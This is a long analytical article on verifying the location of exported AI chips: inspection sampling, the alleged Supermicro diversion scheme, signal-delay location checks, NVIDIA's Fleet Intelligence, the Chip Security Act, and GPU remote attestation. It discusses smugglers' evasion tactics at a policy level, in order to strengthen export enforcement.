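A lender can probably accept that, because losing one server in 256 barely affects its collateral. An export authority may be unable to, because sending even one server to China without a licence is a violation. If one server is missing, a sample of 52 will fail to reveal the gap about four times in five. Inspectors who drew a fresh sample each time would need 14 visits, or about three and a half years of quarterly inspections, to reach a 95 percent chance of finding it. They therefore have to check every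 server when even one missing server matters.

The calculation also depends on how the chips went missing. Thirteen servers contain 104 chips. If the operator had instead removed one chip from each of 104 servers, a random sample of six servers would have a 96 percent chance of including an incomplete one. But the inspectors would have to check all eight chips in each sampled server, because the outside labels would all be correct.

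### When the host chooses the sample or knows the date

The formula assumes that every server has an equal chance of selection. If the operator chooses which servers to show, it can show 243 genuine ones before it runs out, so a sample of 52 has no chance of finding the gap. The operator can also do this covertly, by saying that some aisles are closed for maintenance or that a certain customer cannot be disturbed. Inspectors should record any such exclusion as a failed check on those servers and return later to check them.

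Inspectors should also draw the sample in the building, on their own device, and start reading numbers at once. If they send the list the evening before, the operator has a night to produce convincing substitutes for the missing servers on it. A sample of 52 will contain, on average, between two and three of the 13 missing servers, and producing that many substitutes is much easier than producing 13.

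An operator that knows the date of the visit can defeat even a full count, just as a broker can hide a shortfall from auditors by borrowing securities for the day. If the 13 servers are working for a prohibited customer at another site in the region, the operator can bring them back for the inspection, let the inspectors correctly count 256 working servers, and then send the 13 away again.

An unannounced second visit soon afterwards could catch this. Simultaneous visits to several sites could too, just as simultaneous snapshots would expose crypto exchanges that lend each other coins. Inspectors can also make the schedule random. If they draw lots every week with a 1 in 26 chance of a visit, the operator will receive two visits a year on average and has an 87 percent chance of at least one. The operator can't relax after a visit, because the chance of another is the same the following week.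 However, this schedule is likely to miss short absences. If the servers are away for eight weeks, the chance of a visit during that time is about 27 percent.

### Live video and posted hardware

Sending inspectors abroad is expensive, and IAPS considers on-site inspections best suited to high-risk exports rather than routine use. It says live video is cheaper but easier to stage, and that AI could generate the images.

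Video is most useful when the inspector directs the camera. The inspector can pick a rack at random, ask the operator's employee to walk there without interrupting the video, have a server opened, and read out a number for the employee to enter into the machine. This rules out a recording made in advance. It doesn't prove where the hall is, because one data centre looks much like another. The inspector also cannot touch or weigh anything.

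The operator could also post selected hardware to the inspector, who can open it and test it in a laboratory. No other method gives better evidence that a particular chip is genuine, but it doesn't show where the chip was before it was posted. A short deadline for posting would make it harder to fetch the chip from another country first, and customs records would help to confirm where the parcel was sent from.

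Posting many servers is also impractical. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms and earns no rent while it is away. If each server is gone for two weeks, a sample of 52 would cost about $350,000 in lost rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. A sample of five would cost about $34,000 but would have only a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the 13 missing servers.

| Method | Main cost | What it can prove | What a dishonest host can stage |
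|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Travel and inspectors' time | That these machines are here and working today | Relabelled or borrowed machines, if it has notice |
| Live video | A few hours on each side | That machines with these numbers are somewhere and running | The location, the picture and anything off camera |
| Posted hardware | Freight and lost rent | That this chip is genuine and works | Where the chip was before posting |

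An authority with few inspectors could use video widely and visit sites in person where the video raises doubts. It should also visit some sites where the video looked perfect, because the call could have been staged.

### US end-use checks

BIS calls its own inspections end-use checks. According to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026), they consist of pre-licence checks on a foreign company before BIS approves an export, and post-shipment verifications after delivery. Only a post-shipment verification can establish whether the chips are where they should be.

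End-use checks in fiscal year 2024 numbered more than 1,400 across 60 countries, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki. They covered every kind of controlled product, so only some can have involved chips. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025 (Congress.wiki, 2025), and the proposed legislation would place at least 20 at US embassies and consulates.

If those 11 officers had made all 1,400 checks, each would have made about 127 a year. Visiting Malaysia's 55 operating data centres twice a year would mean 110 visits, almost as many as one officer's annual checks. However, a visit with functional tests would probably take longer than an average check.

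In practice, other officials make some of the checks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, found that for firearms exports BIS relied partly on staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote US exports. GAO concluded that BIS could not be sure these staff were qualified and impartial. Deciding whether a server contains genuine H100s takes much more training than reading labels.

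The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested about $239 million for the bureau's defence-related work, roughly double the 2024 amount, and described end-use checks as a critical part of that work. IAPS reports that the administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal 2027, but doubts that even this would close the gap in resources.

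### The Supermicro indictment

A March 2026 indictment charges Supermicro's cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege an attempt to deceive both the manufacturer's auditors and a US government inspector.

The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to the Southeast Asian company. That company allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million of servers were allegedly diverted within a few weeks in April and May 2025, but the release does not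 state that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants and others staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a later Commerce Department inspection, with labels and serial numbers prepared in advance. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025 and identifies it as a post-shipment verification.

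According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, the manufacturer's suspicious compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data centre space for its purchases. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that one auditor allegedly received photographs and videos of the staged servers while being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

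These remain allegations against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company. Reuters' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 9 October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his expected sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

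Supermicro says it is a victim. In August its independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, although the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. On 13 November Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating the company and complained of limited cooperation, which Supermicro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

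### Switching on one server

If the allegations are true, an inspector could have read every serial number in the warehouse and found them all in order. But if nearly all the servers were replicas, an inspector who opened one at random and tried to switch it on would almost certainly have discovered the deception.

If a warehouse lacks the power or cooling to run a server at full load, an inspector can still look inside the server or take it somewhere that has enough. Long storage is a reason to ask questions, because a server with eight H100s could earn about $175,000 a year if customers rented it around the clock at $2.50 per chip-hour. A buyer with thousands of them in boxes should have a good explanation. If the buyer says it has leased a data centre that will open soon, the inspector should confirm the lease with the data centre's operator.

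Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, according to prosecutors. Inspectors could therefore learn more from footage of the days before a visit than from the visit itself. They could make access to that footage a condition of the export.

Reviewing transactions on paper is a poor substitute for inspecting chips on site. Gerut reports that Supermicro's board commissioned a review in 2024, in which a director examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. Court records suggest that the alleged diversion scheme was already under way by then.

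The replicas were allegedly ready before the government inspector arrived, so notice of the visit probably mattered as much as the method of inspection. A contract or export condition that requires only "periodic" audits would not solve this, because a visit on the same date every year would satisfy it. The condition should state how much notice the operator receives, who chooses the sample and how many servers the inspector may switch on. It should also treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

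Operators have some fair objections to surprise visits. They have promised customers confidentiality, they must escort visitors through secure halls, and the only engineer who can take a server out of service may be away. Host governments may also want to know when foreign officials are coming. Nuclear inspectors face similar objections and have handled them by giving short notice. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted, inspectors generally give 24 hours' notice of a visit to check for undeclared material or activities, and as little as two hours if they are already at the site. In two hours, an operator might be able to change a few labels, but could hardly bring back 13 servers from another country or fill a warehouse with replicas.

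## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

Even an unannounced inspection shows only where servers are on the day of the visit. To know where they are for the rest of the year, a regulator needs a check cheap enough to repeat every day. Ping-based, or delay-based, location verification is meant to be such a check. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a chip that responds quickly to a message must be close to the computer that sent it.

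### How the exchange works

The sending computer is a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. One round of the check has four steps:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark server stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's public key, which the chip maker supplies.
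4. The landmark server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number must be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance on a computer near the landmark. The signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place, as long as nobody has copied the key out of the chip.

Because the signal travels both ways, the distance d is at most half the round-trip time t multiplied by the signal's speed v:

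d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, or two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A chip can therefore be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If signing took 5 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be 500 km away. The verifier could subtract those 5 milliseconds, but an owner who got the chip to sign in 1 millisecond could make it seem 400 km closer than it was. Subtracting nothing is safer, though it gives a looser limit on the chip's distance.

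The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a way to reduce this problem in 1993. In their protocol, a device answers a rapid series of one-bit challenges, which require almost no computation, and then signs a record of the whole exchange. For chips, the quick answers would have to depend on a secret that even the chip's owner cannot learn. Otherwise the owner could give the secret to a computer beside the landmark.

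### A two-millisecond reply from Johor

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a challenge to one of the leasing company's H100s in Johor, and the signed reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200 km from the landmark. Most of Johor is within that distance, but so are Singapore, the Indonesian island of Batam and part of Sumatra.

The chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest points are about 2,200 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 22 milliseconds through fibre. Hainan, an island province off China's south coast, is closer, at about 1,970 km, so a reply from there would take at least 19.7 milliseconds. Real replies would take longer, because cables do not run in straight lines.

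Radio links and hollow-core fibre can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use that speed in the formula. A 2-millisecond reply could then have come from up to 300 km away, which is still far from China. A reply from the mainland would need almost 15 milliseconds.

This result would be enough for an export authority that only wants to know whether the chip is in China. A hospital that must keep its records in Malaysia would still need an inspection or the data centre operator's confirmation, because only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore.

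Timing is also less useful in countries that border China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to sign, it would fail that test even in the same building as the landmark.

### Why a slow reply proves little

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem closer than the speed of the signal allows. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark. If a congested network slowed the reply from the H100 in Johor to 60 milliseconds, the measurement would place the chip only within 6,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes nearly all of China.

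The verifier can reduce the effect of congestion by sending many challenges and using only the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, the verifier has grounds for an investigation but no proof of smuggling.

This asymmetry helps an export authority, since a smuggler wants a chip in China to seem close to Singapore. However, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that a well-equipped smuggler could use dark fibre, which is cable that carries no other traffic. Signals on it avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet.

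A smuggler could use dark fibre to fool a verifier who relied on typical internet speeds rather than the physical limit. Suppose replies from southern China normally take at least 40 milliseconds to reach Singapore, and the verifier accepts anything under 35 as proof that a chip is elsewhere. A smuggler with a direct line and a 25-millisecond reply would pass. With a cutoff of 13 milliseconds, the minimum from Hainan even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the same smuggler would fail. The stricter cutoff requires more landmarks, because honest chips must be close enough to one to meet it.

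### GPS and network addresses

Other ways of locating a device are more precise but much easier to fake. The table gives IAPS's estimates of their accuracy.

| Method | Typical accuracy | How an owner could fake it | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Broadcast false satellite signals, with equipment costing about $200 | Satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre |
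| Network topology | 50 to 500 metres in most cities | Falsify the network data or route traffic through another place | May require an antenna on the chip |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Copy the chip's key, or use a faster line than the verifier allowed for | Needs landmarks near the chips |

Topology methods infer a device's location from the networks around it, such as mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, or from the internet address through which it connects. An address can be misleading. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 32 B300s at Chinese internet addresses through monitoring pages that anyone could open. B300s are advanced NVIDIA chips that need a US licence for shipment to China. Lava cautioned that the chips could be elsewhere, with a proxy or tunnel routing their traffic through China (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China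 IPs*, 2026).

Signal timing could establish where the chips are if their operators cooperated. A signed reply to a landmark in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds would prove that a chip was in or near Guangdong, the neighbouring Chinese province. An operator with smuggled chips would have no reason to let them reply.

### Measured accuracy, landmarks and cost

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in only 0.32 milliseconds, so such accuracy requires a landmark close to the data centre and almost no processing delay. For most purposes, knowing the country or region is enough.

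Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, using landmarks on Google's commercial cloud service. The demonstration suggests that chips already in use could answer the challenges without new hardware. It is weaker evidence of how the method would work against an owner trying to cheat.

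The published cost estimates are low but differ considerably. IAPS says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million over four years would pay for only ten landmarks. Ten would not cover the world, but they might be enough to check a few large clusters of data centres, since a single landmark in Singapore could cover all of Johor.

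Even $12.5 million would buy fewer than 50 servers at $264,108 each, the price in the customs record from Shanghai. Renting landmarks from cloud companies could reduce the cost further, but the verifier would have to trust those companies about where their servers are.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's own location software is called Fleet Intelligence. TechInformed, citing a Reuters report, described an early version as an optional program that customers would install themselves. It would estimate a chip's location partly from how long the chip took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* also described the software as opt-in.

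NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, mainly as a tool for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs. In its announcement, the company says the program on the customer's servers only reads data and cannot change their configuration. The program's code is public, so customers can check what it collects. NVIDIA also describes an inventory that groups machines by site, but does not mention in the announcement locating them by signal delay.

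On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites and that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Use of the software has been voluntary until now, so smugglers are unlikely to have used it.

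NVIDIA has not announced a start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses communication delay along with other server data, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. NVIDIA could refuse to supply them, but it has a commercial interest in keeping them as customers.

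The software would be less useful for the H100s in Johor than for newer chips. It can monitor H100s, but NVIDIA says it supports remote attestation by the chips themselves only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. In Johor, BIS would therefore depend on reports from a program running on the operator's own machines. The H100 demonstration suggests that NVIDIA could add chip attestation for H100s through software.

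### Chips that do not answer

A landmark can only locate a chip that is switched on and connected to a network, so it can't locate chips in a warehouse, on a ship or in a disconnected server. Smugglers often move chips before anyone has installed them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that the usual method is to import GPUs legally into Malaysia or another third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China. A chip smuggled this way might never respond to a landmark.

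The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that should respond and a date by which each must first respond. A chip registry could provide both. Without one, the verifier could not tell a missing chip from an unsold one.

Even with a list, most silent chips may have an innocent explanation. Suppose a million chips are supposed to respond, but 30,000 are silent because of repairs or network faults and 10,000 because smugglers have taken them to China. Only a quarter of the silent chips would be smuggled. Investigating all 40,000 would be a huge task, but investigators could make it manageable by looking for patterns. In Johor, ordinary failures would affect about 41 chips a year, scattered across many servers. It would be much more suspicious if 13 whole servers stopped responding on the same day.

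Governments could enforce location checks by having chips slow down or stop working when they cannot prove their location. IAPS calls this region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in certain parts of the world. NVIDIA strongly opposes building a "kill switch" into its chips, but delay-based verification does not require one.

The method's main advantage over inspections is that it can check servers more often. If an operator sent 13 servers away for eight weeks between inspections, and landmarks challenged every server daily at random times, each of the 13 would miss 56 checks or answer them from too far away. The operator could claim that the servers were under repair, but would then need repair records for all of them.

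Signal delay cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The 1,000 chips that the Chinese-owned tenants rent in Johor would pass every location check, because nobody has moved them.

### CSET's comparison with inspections

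CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of locating exported chips in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, judging each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised the findings in an interview with Tavenner.

CSET examined five categories of method: physical inspections, inspections of hardware sent by post, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network topology and signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. It recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

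The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. Feldgoise still told Tavenner that signal delay has "serious limitations" and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

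Running so many scenarios guards against a wrong guess about any one number, such as the cost of an inspection, but not against an assumption that all the scenarios share. The comparison is particularly sensitive to assumptions about how many diverted chips will ever connect to a network where a landmark can reach them, and whether a chip that fails to respond counts as detected. If it does, the method gets credit for finding chips that an inspector may still have to look for.

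At an assumed $10,000 per visit, the $12.5 million a year for a large landmark network would pay for 1,250 inspections, nearly as many as BIS makes in a year for all products. The landmarks could challenge every connected chip every day, while each inspection would cover one site on one day. But if thousands of chips didn't respond and BIS had no money left to investigate, the agency might not recover many of them.

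CSET's finding therefore supports using signal delay as the routine check, but does little to justify cutting inspections. CSET expects location verification mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

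The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips. The original bill had a deadline of 180 days. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the requirement would apply when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. The wording suggests that the H100s already in Johor would be exempt until someone moved them or transferred them to another company. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification", but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the Act became law.

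The Act would not necessarily require signal timing. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
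- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

Rehman notes that the committee's version also treats inspections and signal timing as alternatives and leaves the choice to Commerce. The Act's effect will therefore depend heavily on what Commerce accepts. If it accepts certification, for example, an export authority could be left relying on the chip owner's records.

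In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding chip security provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for an assessment of mechanisms that could show whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed". Signal timing could help detect diversion, but not illegal access to a chip that stayed in its approved location.

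By November, the Senate's defence bill included the Chip Security Act. The Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the Act had changed only minimally and would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

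As of early December 2026, the Act is not law. Congress has not published the final defence bill or voted on it. The bill is likely to pass, since Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment on his account. But NVIDIA now plans to make its own location software compulsory for many foreign customers, so it is hard to argue that the whole idea is infeasible. The plan does not show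 whether the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that required location features would make chips less secure. Lava's findings give this objection some support. Lava located chips through exposed monitoring pages and also found a flaw in the NVIDIA tool behind those pages that let outsiders crash the monitoring. NVIDIA has since fixed the flaw.

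A timing check needs much less information than a monitoring tool, because a chip only has to sign a random number, not reveal its customer's data or accept commands. The chip can also open the connection itself, so the operator doesn't have to let outsiders connect to its machines. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since any added software may have flaws. Governments that want to limit the risk should require a small program that handles only the timing check, rather than a full monitoring service.

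Cost is a less convincing objection if it means only the cost of the landmarks. Compliance could cost companies considerably more, especially if slow approval of their systems delays sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was referring mainly to the November export rule, but location checks could add to that burden.

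The most serious commercial objection is that foreign customers may stop buying American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the Act to a 1998 law that placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. He voted for that law, but says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to develop satellites without American parts. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

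The satellite precedent is a fair warning, although a location check is less of a burden than weapons-style licensing. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence. It took place in China, where export controls already keep out NVIDIA's best chips, so it is little help in predicting whether a Malaysian company would switch to Huawei to avoid a location check.

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that location verification would increase American exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it knew where the chips went. The increase depends on BIS treating buyers who accept the checks more favourably. Rudometkin told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

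## Proving which hardware a rented machine runs on

A signal-delay check locates whichever chip signs the reply, so it is useful only if the verifier knows which chip that is. An inspector in the data center can read the chip's serial number, but a tenant or auditor with only a cloud login must rely on what the provider's software shows.

### What a cloud login can hide

Cloud providers commonly rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share a physical server. A program called a hypervisor creates them and assigns each one the processors, memory and GPUs it can use. The provider normally runs the hypervisor and so controls much of what the tenant can find out about the hardware.

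The hypervisor can withhold a GPU's serial number or show a false one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a tenant who can run programs on a rented GPU but can't read its serial number or check its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. A dishonest provider or reseller could give this tenant a different GPU from the one advertised, or move the work to another GPU after the tenant has checked the first.

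Tenants also can't easily tell how many others share their chip. The provider can divide the chip between several tenants or let them take turns using all of it. A tenant may notice that its work runs slowly, but the cause could also be its own code or a busy network.

An operator can even present one chip as two. Suppose the operator in Johor has promised the reseller 1,536 GPUs but has set aside only 1,472. It could make 64 of them appear in two virtual machines each, under different serial numbers, and a user of either machine would find a working H100.

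### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation gives the tenant evidence that the hypervisor cannot forge, because the chip itself signs it. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although the company's Fleet Intelligence software supports it only on newer chips. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process partly by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software on a server with H100s. It has five steps:

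1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. The key is unique to that chip and nobody can change it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. It signs the public half of the attestation key with the burned-in key.
3. A verifier program collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It checks each signature, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the one on the server. It also asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of them.
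4. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU puts the number in its report and signs the report with the attestation key, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The verifier compares the report's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. The report has room for 64 measurements, and the check fails if any of them doesn't match.

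The verifier program runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so an outside auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the program. NVIDIA's system therefore works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the hypervisor can't read it. The main processor signs its own report on the software the virtual machine started with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how an outsider checks the two reports together. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the virtual machine only after the checks succeed.

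### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip of a given model, running approved firmware, answered a fresh challenge. The certificate is unique to the chip, so an auditor can also use it to recognise the same chip later. To match the chip with an invoice or a lender's list, the auditor still needs a record linking the certificate to a serial number, which the chip maker is best placed to supply.

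The attestation report doesn't identify the chip's owner. NVIDIA issued the certificate before the first sale, and it stays the same when a leasing company buys the chip or pledges it to a lender. The report also doesn't show which building the chip is in, so a chip in Shanghai would sign the same kind of report as one in Johor.

Exclusive use is harder to judge. While a confidential virtual machine has an encrypted connection to a GPU, the hypervisor can't read the tenant's data in the GPU's protected memory. But Gu and colleagues assume that whoever controls the server can detach a GPU or reassign it to another virtual machine. A signed report therefore doesn't prove that the tenant still had the chip an hour later, or for the whole month billed. A tenant that wants such proof has to repeat the challenge at times the provider can't predict.

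### Tying a virtual machine to a data centre

Engineers have tried for years to add the missing location information. Route Fifty (2013) reported that a US government centre had demonstrated a way for cloud users to confirm that their work was running in a secure location, using a key in the hardware. Newer methods add a statement from someone who knows where the server is.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip on the server's main board. The chip has its own key, and the cloud provider issues a certificate stating that the chip with this key is in one of its data centres. The verifier then asks for two signed reports, one from the main processor about the virtual machine and one based on the security chip.

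It is difficult to prove that both reports come from the same server. Without that proof, a dishonest host could run the virtual machine in its own basement and forward the second request to a server in a Google data centre, giving the verifier two genuine reports from different servers. Rezabek and colleagues prevent this by having the virtual machine include a code for the second report's signing key in its own report. That key works only on a server that has started with approved software, and the verifier also checks that the software measurements in the two reports agree.

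They built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and proved, in a formal model, that it resists a host who controls all the software. They don't claim that it resists a host who tampers with the hardware. They assume that a cloud provider wouldn't do this because it would lose more in reputation than it could gain.

Google now offers a simpler check. Every suitable Intel processor has a unique platform number, which appears in the certificate behind its signed report. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can look up this number in a public registry of Google's servers. The entry gives the server's region or zone and the date Google last renewed its certificates. A second check confirms that the report belongs to the customer's own virtual machine. Flashbots, a company that already uses the registry, notes that it works only for Google's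 servers.

Intel is developing a version for any provider. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular server platform belongs to a named owner. The draft defines the owner as the organisation that operates and controls the platform, so in Johor the statement would probably name the operator, not the leasing company that holds title. Owners, cloud providers or fleet managers would sign these statements, not Intel. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. If the operator sold a server after one year, a verifier could keep accepting the old statement for another four years unless it learned of the sale some other way.

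According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, the alliance keeps a public registry that links processors' hardware numbers to verified facilities, and several members have to check and sign each entry so that the registry doesn't rely on one signer.

All these methods suit the hospital that must keep its records in one country, if it trusts its cloud provider and only wants to confirm that it is dealing with that provider. They are much less suitable for BIS, because the operator in Johor would be certifying the location of its own servers, and it is one of the firms BIS would be checking. A registry with several independent signers would be better evidence, but only if some of them had visited the building.

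### When the key is not enough

People with physical access to the hardware have already defeated attestation keys of this kind. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that vendors don't claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. That limit is reasonable when a customer rents from a provider it trusts, but it is a serious weakness when the suspect has the chips in its own building, as a smuggler would. A smuggler who copied a chip's key could send the chip to China and have a decoy in Malaysia respond to attestation requests in its place.

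One proposal is to identify the chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between any two chips of the same model, which affect how fast their parts work. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used speed differences between a GPU's execution units to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser. Researchers developed the technique to show how websites could track people, but an export authority could use the same differences to track chips.

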